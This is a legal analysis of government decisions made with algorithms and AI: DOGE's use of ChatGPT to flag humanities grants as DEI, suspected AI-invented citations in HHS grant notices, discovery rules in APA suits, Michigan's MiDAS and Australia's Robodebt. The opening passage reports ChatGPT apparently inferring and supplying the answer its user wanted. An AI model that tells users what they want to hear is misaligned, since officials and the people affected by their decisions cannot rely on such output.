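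ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for preserving old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answer Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, because such systems readily agree with their users, but it has not been established.

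Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to make the final lists. He and Cavanaugh also targeted grants simply because the Biden administration had awarded them. McMahon found that the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, 1,057 of them because it considered them related to DEI. There was no example of Fox disagreeing with one of ChatGPT's reasons and sparing the grant.

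Congress had given authority over the grants to the endowment's chair. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT and testified that he did not consider AI suitable for the task. He had noticed that the reasons the spreadsheet gave for cancelling some projects showed no link to DEI, and he asked Fox to let those projects continue. But he added, "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The cancellation letters went out under McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed.

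McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". Judge McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The judge wrote that an official in that position "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority".

This is the closest any of these courts came to treating an official's ignorance as a legal defect. But McMahon used that ignorance as evidence that DOGE had made decisions that belonged to the chair. The emails and the rejected recommendation supported the same conclusion. If McDonald had chosen the grants himself with a chatbot he did not understand, this part of the case would have been much weaker. The ruling fits the older cases about subdelegation, in which courts ask whether the right official actually made the decision.

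McMahon also held that the government had violated freedom of speech by cancelling grants for the views they seemed to express, and had violated equal protection by choosing which grants to cancel based on characteristics such as race, religion and sex. She rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT, pointing out that lawyers caught filing briefs with citations invented by AI could have made the same excuse, but most had accepted their punishment.

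Fox had defended some of ChatGPT's answers under oath. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, as DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, since it was "focused on a singular race". For that grant, the problem was the test he applied, which a better understanding of ChatGPT would not have made lawful.

The Free Speech Center reports that on May 7, 2026, McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary and capricious under the APA. Recent emergency orders from the U.S. Supreme Court had made it doubtful that an ordinary federal court could hear such a claim about cancelled grants, and the constitutional claims already entitled the grant holders to the same relief.

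### Studies that did not exist

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to require every programme to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how a healthy body functions. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the funding notices included seven citations to support the idea. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and organisations that sued, checked them and found problems with five.

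Two of the articles appeared not to exist. The other three had real authors, but the journals named in the notices had never published the articles. Talmor found similar articles by the same authors elsewhere, and these did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions.

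In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, decided that August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was voicing a suspicion and did not find that anyone at the department had used AI. Language models do invent references like these, mixing real authors with plausible titles and the wrong journals, but a careless person could also have copied them from an unreliable document.

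Cooper could criticise the citations without settling where they came from. He accepted that the department could choose its own approach to teenage pregnancy, but under the APA it could not impose conditions that Congress had not intended or that were unreasonable or unexplained. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective, and the department acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Even genuine citations would have had to show that the approach worked.

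The case supports Jones and Ünel's view that courts can judge an agency's evidence without asking whether a person or a model wrote the text. It also shows a practical weakness in any duty that applies only to officials who use AI. If the department does not say how it wrote the notices, a claimant first has to prove that it used AI. A general duty to check that cited studies exist and support the statements they are cited for would avoid this problem.

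### Where a duty to understand would have changed the result

Claimants in Idaho, Arkansas and the humanities case won on due process, public notice, limits on who may decide, and constitutional rights, without a general rule that an official must understand the software. Anyone arguing for a new duty to understand it therefore has to show what that duty would add.

A clause like the one for the home-care director would have added most in Arkansas. The argument about public notice would have ended once the department adopted the algorithm through a valid rule, but the clause would have given disabled people a separate objection that an emergency rule could not remove. Cuts would have had no effect until an official published the tool's measured error rates and the reasons for relying on it. The agency would have struggled to produce an honest statement, because it had missed errors that the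 claimants' lawyers found.

In Idaho, a duty to understand the tool would mainly have saved time. The cuts were made in 2011, and the court did not rule on the tool behind them until 2016. If the programme manager had needed a measured error rate before making the cuts, the department would have had to test the tool first, and its lawyers could hardly have told it later to stop testing. Requiring her only to know that the tool made errors would have achieved less, because she already estimated that 15% of participants might need more money.

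The duty would have only partly helped the Houston teachers. A district official could not have signed a statement about error rates without testing the scores or persuading SAS to help, so the district might have bought a different tool. But an average error rate would not have let a teacher check how her own score was calculated. She would still have needed access to the method or a reliable way to have the score recalculated.

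A duty to know how the list was made would not have changed the outcome of the humanities case, although it might have given McDonald a reason to withhold his name. The duty would matter more if an agency head applied a lawful test badly. Suppose a chair personally asked ChatGPT which projects would reach the fewest people and cancelled those, without checking whether it could predict this. The chair would have the authority to decide and would not be punishing anyone for their views. The grant holders might have only an APA claim, which a federal court might be unable to hear. A new duty would help them only if Congress also made clear which court could enforce it.

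Calo and Citron argue more broadly that ignorance is a problem in itself. Legislatures give agencies power largely because they expect agencies to have expertise and adapt to new circumstances. An agency that buys a system it cannot understand or correct weakens the case for giving it that power. None of these courts adopted that argument. It is a good reason for a legislature to demand more of agencies, but a judge would struggle to turn it into a test because agencies have always bought some of their expertise from outsiders.

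In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem doubts that existing judicial review is enough for decisions made with AI. Courts cannot see an official's private motives, so they check the procedure and the stated reasons instead. Salem argues that this compromise is necessary for human officials because governments cannot do without them, but agencies can choose not to use AI. Agency staff also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak up about a bad decision. A commercial model may have learned from social media posts that an agency could never lawfully consider, and the agency may have no way to tell whether those posts influenced the result.

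The cases so far only partly support this worry. Idaho's tool was a spreadsheet of dollar amounts that an analyst could explain, and the obstacle in Houston was a vendor's secrecy. ChatGPT was opaque by nature, but the written record of Fox's question and the answers was damning enough. None of these courts had to rule on a model whose individual results no official could explain, but which the agency had tested well and used for a lawful purpose, with proper notice and a working appeal. These precedents would do little for a claimant facing such a model, and a duty that covered only error rates and known risks might not help her either, because the agency could meet it.

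## How much discovery would such a duty bring into lawsuits?

Suppose the woman's lawyer wants to prove that the programme director did not understand the home-care model. The obvious way is to demand the director's emails about the model and question the director under oath before the hearing, which US lawyers call a deposition. In an ordinary federal lawsuit, each side can take up to ten depositions of up to seven hours each without asking the judge. A typical APA case has none, and agencies have reason to fear that a duty on officials to understand what they rely on would change that.

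### Why APA cases have so little discovery

The main obstacle to discovery is the record rule. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the federal bank regulator had rejected an application to open a bank in South Carolina with only a brief explanation. An appeals court ordered a full new hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should review the record the agency already had rather than create a new one. If the explanation was too thin to review, the trial court could ask officials for a fuller one. The agency assembles the record itself, and courts normally look only at what it "has compiled to support its decision", as Justice Gorsuch wrote in *In re Dep't of Commerce* (2018).

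Judges also start by trusting the agency about what belongs in the record. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes this presumption of regularity as an assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. Courts have questioned it more in recent years, but a claimant who suspects that an agency left out a bad test result still needs some evidence that the result exists before a judge will order a search for it.

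The 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects officials from being questioned in court about how they reached a decision. Lawyers for the market agencies had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length on the witness stand about how he studied the record and consulted his staff, and had emphasized a memo from one of his officials that he had disregarded. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that he "should never have been subjected to this examination", and compared him to a judge, whose independence such questioning would destroy. The justices acknowledged that this point did not affect whether his order was valid, but courts have relied on it ever since.

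Finally, a privilege for internal deliberations lets agencies withhold advice and opinions that staff wrote before a decision, such as the DDT summaries in *Montrose*. The privilege is meant to let staff be frank, and it generally does not cover plain facts. An agency might withhold an analyst's memo arguing that a 12% error rate was too high, but it would struggle to withhold the error rate itself.

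### When judges look beyond the record

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without making formal findings, and the government tried to defend it with statements that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court found these inadequate and allowed the trial court to make the officials who took part testify to explain the decision. It added that where an official has made findings, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before such questioning. An official who gives no written reasons is therefore more likely to be questioned than one who does. Gavoor and Platt (2020) trace the courts' power to cross-examine agency decision-makers to this case.

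A challenger can also show that the record is incomplete. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the New York Attorney General (2018) called both grounds well established. But judges rarely find that a challenger has shown bad faith. According to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, every federal appeals court recognises the exception, but the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use it.

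The best-known recent case in which a court did use it began in March 2018, when Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce voting rights law. New York and other states sued. That June, Ross conceded in a memo that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office, and that he and his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

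The trial judge allowed discovery in July. According to the case brief *Department Of Commerce v. New York*, the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record. The states' lawyers also questioned Ross's three closest advisers, who repeatedly said only Ross could answer. In September the judge ordered Ross to be deposed for up to four hours (Furman, 2018, *State of New York v. United States Department of Commerce*). The Supreme Court put that order on hold, and Ross never testified in the case.

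Furman held an eight-day trial in November and ruled in January 2019, about six and a half months after opening discovery. His ruling, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2019), mentions at least 14 attempts by the government to halt the case. Furman found several APA violations from the administrative record alone and wrote that the other evidence only confirmed them. But the states could not prove that Ross had meant to discriminate, and Furman thought it impossible to know whether questioning him would have enabled them to prove it.

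The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with part of this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). It held that Ross had enough evidence for his choice and had not breached the Census Act, but it sent the decision back because his explanation did not match the evidence in the record. It also found that Furman had ordered the wider discovery too early, although the pages later added to the record justified the order. The APA claims rested mostly on documents, while the claim about Ross's intentions failed without his testimony.

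### Discovery in constitutional suits

Claimants can get discovery more easily when they sue under the Constitution. Furman pointed out that a court deciding a claim of deliberate discrimination must examine the sequence of events, what officials said at the time and sometimes their testimony, so the government could not limit that claim to the administrative record. Some judges still limit a constitutional claim against a federal agency to the record when it largely repeats an APA claim.

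The APA does not cover the woman's state department, so she could bring a due process claim in federal court with ordinary discovery, as the Idaho claimants did. They obtained sworn testimony about how Idaho's department had built its tool, and did not have to prove what any official had been thinking. Claimants in suits like hers can already demand test results and question staff, so a new duty would add relatively little discovery. It could add far more in cases against federal agencies, where there is now almost none.

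### Understanding as a fact to prove

The *Morgan* bar is workable because a judge can usually decide whether an official's stated reasons are good without knowing what else the official was thinking. But if a clause requires the director to "understand the tool's material risks and limits", the judge must decide what she understood before finding a breach.

The woman's lawyer would ask when the director read the results of the nurses' test of 500 clients, whether she noticed who had been left out, and how many people a year a 12% error rate would affect. If the director answered well, the lawyer would want to know whether she had learned the answers before she approved the model or while preparing for the deposition. To find out, the lawyer would have to question whoever briefed her and read the briefing notes.

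Under the test Furman applied, a party can question a high-ranking official only in exceptional circumstances, for example if the official has unique first-hand knowledge. Furman stressed that having made the decision is not enough, because lawyers could then question the agency's head in almost every APA case. But only the director has first-hand knowledge of what she understood, so the clause would create an exceptional circumstance every time. She may also be too junior to count as high-ranking, and then the test would not protect her.

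The government's own argument helped bring about the order against Ross. Its lawyers had tried to withhold his staff's papers by arguing that only the ultimate decision-maker's reasons mattered, and Furman cited that argument when he ordered Ross to testify. A statute that named one official and made her knowledge decisive would give courts a similar reason to order her testimony. The agency might also be unable to withhold its internal deliberations as privileged. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency cannot rely on that privilege when the lawsuit is about the government's intent, and a claim about the director's understanding is close to a claim about intent.

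Under the presumption of regularity, a court could presume that the director understood the model, which would limit discovery. The woman could then enforce the duty only if the documents showed that the director did not understand it. They might show, for instance, that nobody had tested the model before the director approved it, so the director could not have known its error rate.

### Discovery under the three versions of the duty

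The table sets out what the woman's lawyer would probably ask for under each version of the clause, assuming that the judge allowed discovery.

| | Duty to understand | Duty to sign a statement | Duty to keep a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Test results, briefing notes, training records, the director's emails and calendar | The statement, the test results behind it, proof that the department applied the safeguards | The file, and any complaints or error reports missing from it |
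| Depositions | The director, the people who briefed her, perhaps the engineer | Normally none, but the director if there are signs that she signed something false | Normally none, but perhaps the system owner |
| Experts | One on the model's risks, perhaps another on what a director should have grasped | A statistician to check the figures | A specialist to look for gaps |
| Vendor secrets | What the vendor told the director, and the weights, to show what she missed | The test data, and the weights only if nobody can check the figures without them | Records of known faults and of changes between versions |

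Under the duty to understand, even a modest case could require depositions of the director, two people who briefed her and the engineer. At up to seven hours each, they could take 28 hours, plus the time lawyers spend preparing the witnesses. One deposition of the director might not be enough for other clients' cases. If she learned about the problem with night-time help in June, clients whose hours dropped in March and in November could each ask what she knew at the time.

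The signed statement avoids most of this, because the same document applies to every client assessed with that version of the model. The woman's lawyer would compare the statement's figures with the test results and check whether a caseworker gave written reasons for the 20-hour cut. An expert might need a few days to check the figures. The lawyer would have little reason to ask the director what she understood, since the director complies by publishing accurate information and applying the safeguards.

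The file could require the largest search for documents, even though it looks like the lightest duty. The illustrative clause requires a record of "known errors" but does not specify who must know about them. If a caseworker emailed a colleague last year complaining that the model undercounts night-time help, the woman's lawyer could argue that the department knew about the error and left it out of the file. Proving this might mean searching every caseworker's email. The lawyers would question few people but might have to read documents on the scale of the 12,000 pages in the census case. A legislature could prevent much of this searching by limiting "known errors" to those that staff report through an official channel, as long as caseworkers have such a channel and managers do not discourage them from using it.

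### New duties as attachment points

In their Knight Institute essay, Wagner and Murillo call new legal requirements "attachment points" because a well-funded opponent can base a lawsuit on them. They draw on research by the law professors Gillian Metzger and Kevin Stack into the procedures that agencies write for themselves. An agency that adopts a careful procedure for building models gets little explicit credit for it in court. Its opponents can argue that the procedure was itself a rule that needed public comment, or that the agency failed to follow it, and they can't make either argument against an agency with no procedure.

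An agency can benefit from explaining its model badly. Challengers can generally litigate only the objections that somebody raised during the comment period. If poorly funded groups cannot follow the model, they will raise fewer objections, and the agency will face fewer lawsuits.

The director's statement for the home-care model shows how this could happen with a signed duty. She promises that nurses will reassess 200 clients every quarter. Suppose some nurses fall ill and the team reassesses only 190. Because a cut that breaches the clause has no effect, a lawyer could argue that every cut that quarter was void. The director would then be sensible to promise 100 next time, or only what she has to. A legislature could reduce the problem by making claimants show that the breach might have affected their own hours. The APA already requires courts to consider whether an agency's error did any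 harm.

Wagner and Murillo propose gentler review for openly developed tools as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. If an agency had not consulted experts and the public about its tool, its opponents could not use that against it.

This would still allow some discovery. An agency that raises the defence has to prove that its consultation was meaningful, so its opponents would want to know who attended the meetings and whether anyone took their advice. But the defence is optional, so the agency can avoid those questions by not raising it. For the same reason, the defence would do nothing about a department that never tested its tool.

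Wagner and Murillo argue from the incentives the law creates and do not count the cases agencies have lost this way. Their fear is also less convincing for home care than for the environmental and health rules they study, because people who lose care hours seldom have money for strategic lawsuits.

### What challengers may never find out

Too much discovery is a concern only if people know they have something to challenge, and Engstrom and Ho describe how much can stay hidden. A vendor's code may be a trade secret, and an agency's own code may be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. Some agencies do not treat software as a record. Even if the code looks flawless, the data used to train the model may be at fault, but privacy law prevents the Social Security Administration from fully disclosing its data on claimants. The agency may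 also have changed the model by the time a court examines it.

Public comment does not necessarily reveal much more. Social Security invited comments on its new process before adopting a model that picks out disability claims for quick approval. It told the public that the model would consider factors such as medical history and treatment, and that a claim would qualify if disability was highly probable. Engstrom and Ho found no further detail.

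Disclosure also helps only people who can make sense of it. In Arkansas, the claimants' lawyer received the algorithm as a 21-page printout, which was extremely hard to examine. Engstrom and Ho think the judge relied on the lack of public notice partly because neither courts nor litigants were able to assess the algorithm itself. Experts could have helped, but if claimants have to hire their own, courts will mostly correct errors that affect people who can afford to.

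A more basic difficulty with language models is that a challenger may not know the agency used one. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), Dooling argues that AI-written explanations of rules can "hide in plain sight". Agencies do not say which rules they drafted with AI, readers may be unable to tell, and the presumption of regularity discourages courts from asking. The public has never known which staff members wrote a rule, but Dooling thinks that because of AI it can no longer assume the agency controlled the writing.

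Jones and Ünel doubt that courts will look into the use of AI behind a sound rule. They urge agencies to disclose that use voluntarily, including which model they used, what information they gave it, at which stages they used it and how staff checked the results. But an agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to, because courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to warnings from former federal officials reported by the Society of Environmental Journalists. That risk may persuade some agencies to use AI more carefully, but others may keep quiet about using it.

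A discovery order cannot recover records that nobody kept. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports on an August 21 memo to agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the memo, prompts are likely to be federal records if staff save them in an agency system and either circulate them or use them for official purposes. Answers that remain on a vendor's platform are not necessarily records. Staff may destroy some short-lived records as soon as they no longer need them, and some intermediate records once they have created the document that follows.

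Suppose a caseworker at a federal benefits agency asks a chatbot whether 30 hours would be enough for a client, reads the answer and closes the window. If she relied on the answer, that counts towards treating the exchange as a federal record, but she may never have saved it. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies in effect shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI use. The National Archives notes that its memo does not cover discovery. A court can demand documents that are not federal records, and an agency must separately preserve evidence once it can expect a lawsuit, but the exchange may be gone by the time the client complains.

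### Getting the facts with less discovery

A legislature could make the signed statement part of the record for every cut, along with the test results and a log of which version of the model produced the figure. The woman's lawyer would then receive them at the start of the case. If the director had not signed a statement, the cut would have no effect, and nobody would need to ask her why she hadn't. Having these documents in the record would also help in an APA case, where the judge may never look at anything outside it.

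The statement should not protect a director who lies in it. If an auditor found that nurses had never tested the model on 500 clients, the claimant would have strong evidence of bad faith, and a judge could order a deposition under the *Overton Park* exception. The legislature would also have to assign someone to check the record, since an agency can omit evidence, as the government at first did with the evidence about ChatGPT in the humanities case.

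To protect vendor secrets, a judge can grant sealed access, which lets the claimant's lawyers and experts see the material but not disclose it. Often the most useful request is to rerun the woman's case with one answer changed, which might take an expert an afternoon. An expert given only the weights would first have to rebuild the calculation. But under sealed access, the woman herself may not be allowed to learn why her hours fell, and the next claimant has to request access again. Wagner and Murillo suggest that where code or data must stay secret, a public body with full access could certify the agency's account of the tool. That would spare each claimant the cost of a separate inspection.

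A neutral expert would help with the unequal resources that Engstrom and Ho describe. Federal judges can appoint one and decide how the two sides share the cost. The judge might ask whether the test results support the 12% figure, and whether the model makes more errors for clients who need help at night. The expert could probably answer the first question exactly but not the second. If 15% of the 500 clients needed help at night, the test included only 75 of them, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The expert would notice if the model's figure was far too low for 30% of these clients, but could not reliably distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 12%. A judge who does not follow the statistics may also accept whatever the expert concludes, so both sides need a chance to question the expert.

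Limited written questions cost the least. Furman refused to accept them as a substitute for Ross's deposition because the states had already tried written questions and still had gaps to fill, and answering more would have taken up Ross's time anyway. The states also could not use them to test Ross's honesty, jog his memory or follow up an evasive reply. Most of those objections matter less when the questions concern dates and numbers.

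The woman's lawyer could ask which version of the model produced the 30 hours, when a caseworker last visited her, whether staff had complained about night-time help, and whether anyone had told the director. Government lawyers would draft the answers carefully, but they have little room to be vague about a version number or the date of a visit. If an answer contradicted the documents, the judge could order a deposition on that point alone and limit it to a few hours, as Furman did with Ross.

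## What happens to the responsible official when the system is wrong?

Suppose the woman's lawyer proves that the home-care model was wrong about her. A court could set the decision aside, so that she gets her 50 hours back. The state could pay her for the months she went without enough help. The department could discipline the programme director. Or the woman could sue the director personally for damages.

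Ordinary APA review can lead only to the first of these consequences, because the court judges only the agency's action. The others depend on different laws. Claimants and investigators tried most of them after scandals over benefits software in Michigan and Australia.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, after developing it with private contractors. The software looked for possible fraud in unemployment claims and decided, without any human involvement, whether claimants had committed it. Judge Alice Batchelder describes how it worked in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a case decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

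An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found that someone's benefits did not fit their income. MiDAS had only quarterly income figures, so it spread each one evenly over 13 weeks. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would calculate that she earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no work, and might flag her for possible fraud.

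The agency's software then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether she had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The second was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and none of the eight possible answers was that she met the conditions. If she chose "I needed the money" or failed to reply within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud against her. Most of the fraud findings resulted from failures to reply in time.

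The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times their value and interest of 1% a month. A person who had received $400 could owe $3,232 after four years. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims and sent letters to whatever address was on file, so many people never saw them. State auditors found that over 90% of calls to the phone number on the letters went unanswered. Patti Cahoo learned that she owed $34,475 when she checked her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy.

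Nobody has established exactly how often MiDAS was wrong. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,427 automated fraud findings, and 93% of them reportedly involved no fraud, which would be almost 21,000 false accusations. Batchelder notes that this figure has since come into question. According to the state's own evidence, MiDAS played a part in 67,740 fraud findings, and the claimants argued that at least half of these (about 33,900) were wrong.

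The agency switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015. Its operating fund had grown by $152 million while it used MiDAS, so its managers had little financial reason to look for false accusations.

### Suing the officials

In 2017 Cahoo and other claimants sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff. A federal statute, section 1983, lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The officials relied on qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The claimant normally has to point to earlier rulings from which a reasonable official would have known that the conduct was unlawful. The rule is meant to give officials fair warning before they face a personal claim.

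The claimants won an early ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), in which the Sixth Circuit had to assume that their allegations were true. These included that MiDAS had ended people's right to benefits and that the agency had seized their tax refunds without a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court had required a hearing before the government stops welfare payments since 1970, and using a computer to make the decision did not exempt the officials from that rule.

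By 2023 the trial judge had narrowed the case, refusing to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected and dismissing the claims against all but two of the agency staff. The two were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency since April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who had headed its policy group. The evidence also showed that the four remaining claimants had not lost current benefits. The agency had used MiDAS to accuse them of fraud over past benefits, and the state took their money months or years later, after sending letters that offered an appeal.

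The Sixth Circuit gave both officials immunity because two of the three appeal judges held that no earlier case had clearly made this unlawful. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand.

Batchelder would have let a jury decide. Geskey had repeatedly advised against using MiDAS's decision rules to find fraud, but Moffett-Massey kept them. She knew the forms might be deficient, and her name was on them under the words "authorized by". Qualified immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law", and Batchelder thought the two officials were offering their incompetence as an excuse.

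The immunity ruling depended on how clear the law was, so it did not matter how well either official understood MiDAS. A state law requiring the home-care director to sign a statement of the model's risks would not necessarily change this. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose immunity from constitutional claims merely because they broke another law or regulation. To make the director pay damages for a false or missing statement, a legislature would have to create a separate right to sue her.

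The June 2023 ruling ended the damages claim against the last of the 19 staff. Claims against two of the contractors, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were still pending.

A federal official would be even harder to sue. Section 1983 generally does not cover federal officials, and the U.S. Supreme Court has "all but eliminated" damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). Someone who lost benefits because of a federal agency's model might get a new decision under the APA and still have no realistic claim against the person who approved the model.

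### Making the state pay

Section 1983 does not allow damages claims against a state itself either. Grant Bauserman and two others therefore sued Michigan's agency in state court under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices allowed the claim. The court held that people can recover money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* adds that the state could not use governmental immunity as a defence.

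About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Michigan agreed in October 2022 to settle the case for $20 million.

This was a better route for the claimants than suing officials, because they did not have to prove who had designed the questionnaire or what that person knew. But the public paid for the settlement, and no official had to explain anything to reach it. The sum was also small compared with the $152 million growth in the agency's fund, although some of that growth presumably came from people who really had committed fraud.

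### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the same kind of averaging. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that recipients reported their pay every fortnight, while the department took their annual pay from tax records. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with each report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the report was correct and demanded money from anyone who could not.

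Suppose a man has no work from July to December, reports this correctly and receives benefits. From January to June he earns A$1,000 a fortnight. His pay for the tax year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that he failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. If he loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplification of the real rules), he will appear to owe A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, even though he owes nothing.

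This method is easy to follow because it only involves dividing by 26, so opacity did not cause the failure. Officials could have found the flaw by asking whether people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight. Many do not, because their work is casual or seasonal.

The averaging was also unlawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that legislation. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The committee approved the proposal, which was one of 51 from the same portfolio. The government stopped relying on averages alone after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful. It cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected. It also paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements,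 according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

### What happened to the Australian officials

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had known about both the averaging and the legal problem, and had done nothing to make sure Cabinet knew. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful.

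The public service then examined the conduct of 16 current and former officials. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, and that 42 of these breaches were failures to act with care and diligence. Four people received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The others had resigned or retired, and the service has no power to punish former staff. In several cases, dismissal might have been recommended if the person had still worked there.

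Two former heads of department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, were among those who escaped sanctions. They had committed 25 of the breaches between them, according to ACOSS, which represents community services. For five years they must disclose the findings if asked when applying for public service work.

The anti-corruption commission finished its own investigation of six people in March 2026. They included Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The commission found that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. Information Age reports that Human Services expected 867,000 cases over three years and could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. Wilson had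 withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and later misdescribed it.

The commission cleared the other four. It accepted that Morrison had relied on his department, which should have told him that the scheme needed new legislation. It did not think ministers had time to re-examine every proposal as an expert would.

Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and neither will be prosecuted over these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could compel both to answer its questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Without Withnell's admission that he had always known about the averaging, a jury might have had a reasonable doubt about his state of mind. By April 2026 the government had published a sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report, and all the investigations it recommended were complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*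 (2026).

The corruption findings were about lying to colleagues and the Ombudsman. The commission stressed that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption, so running an unlawful scheme carelessly was not enough for a finding. It quoted a judge who wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew it was unlawful was "quite another thing".

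Officials can be disciplined without that proof. Under the public service code, they can breach their duty of care and diligence without intending harm, and a sincere belief that they acted properly is no defence. The 42 findings of carelessness are therefore the closest either country came to enforcing a duty to understand. But those findings came years after the scheme began, when many of the officials responsible had left.

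A duty to understand the method would have added nothing in Withnell's case, since he understood it very well. A published statement might have done more, because he would have had to either conceal the averaging from the public or disclose it, in which case any welfare lawyer could have pointed out the problem. The anti-corruption commission's answer was to require an independent legal opinion with any similar budget proposal. It thought competent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in the form Cabinet approved.

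### The moral crumple zone

Officials can also receive too much blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and those who built it.

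One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, although the plant's designers had given them misleading information.

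MiDAS and the automated part of Robodebt had no equivalent of these operators, and the claimants bore the consequences of the errors. Making a person review each case, the obvious remedy, can create a crumple zone. If the home-care department tells its caseworkers to check the model's figure, it can blame the caseworker who approved 30 hours, even if she could not have known that the model undercounts night-time help. Green likewise warns that human oversight shifts responsibility from leaders to front-line staff.

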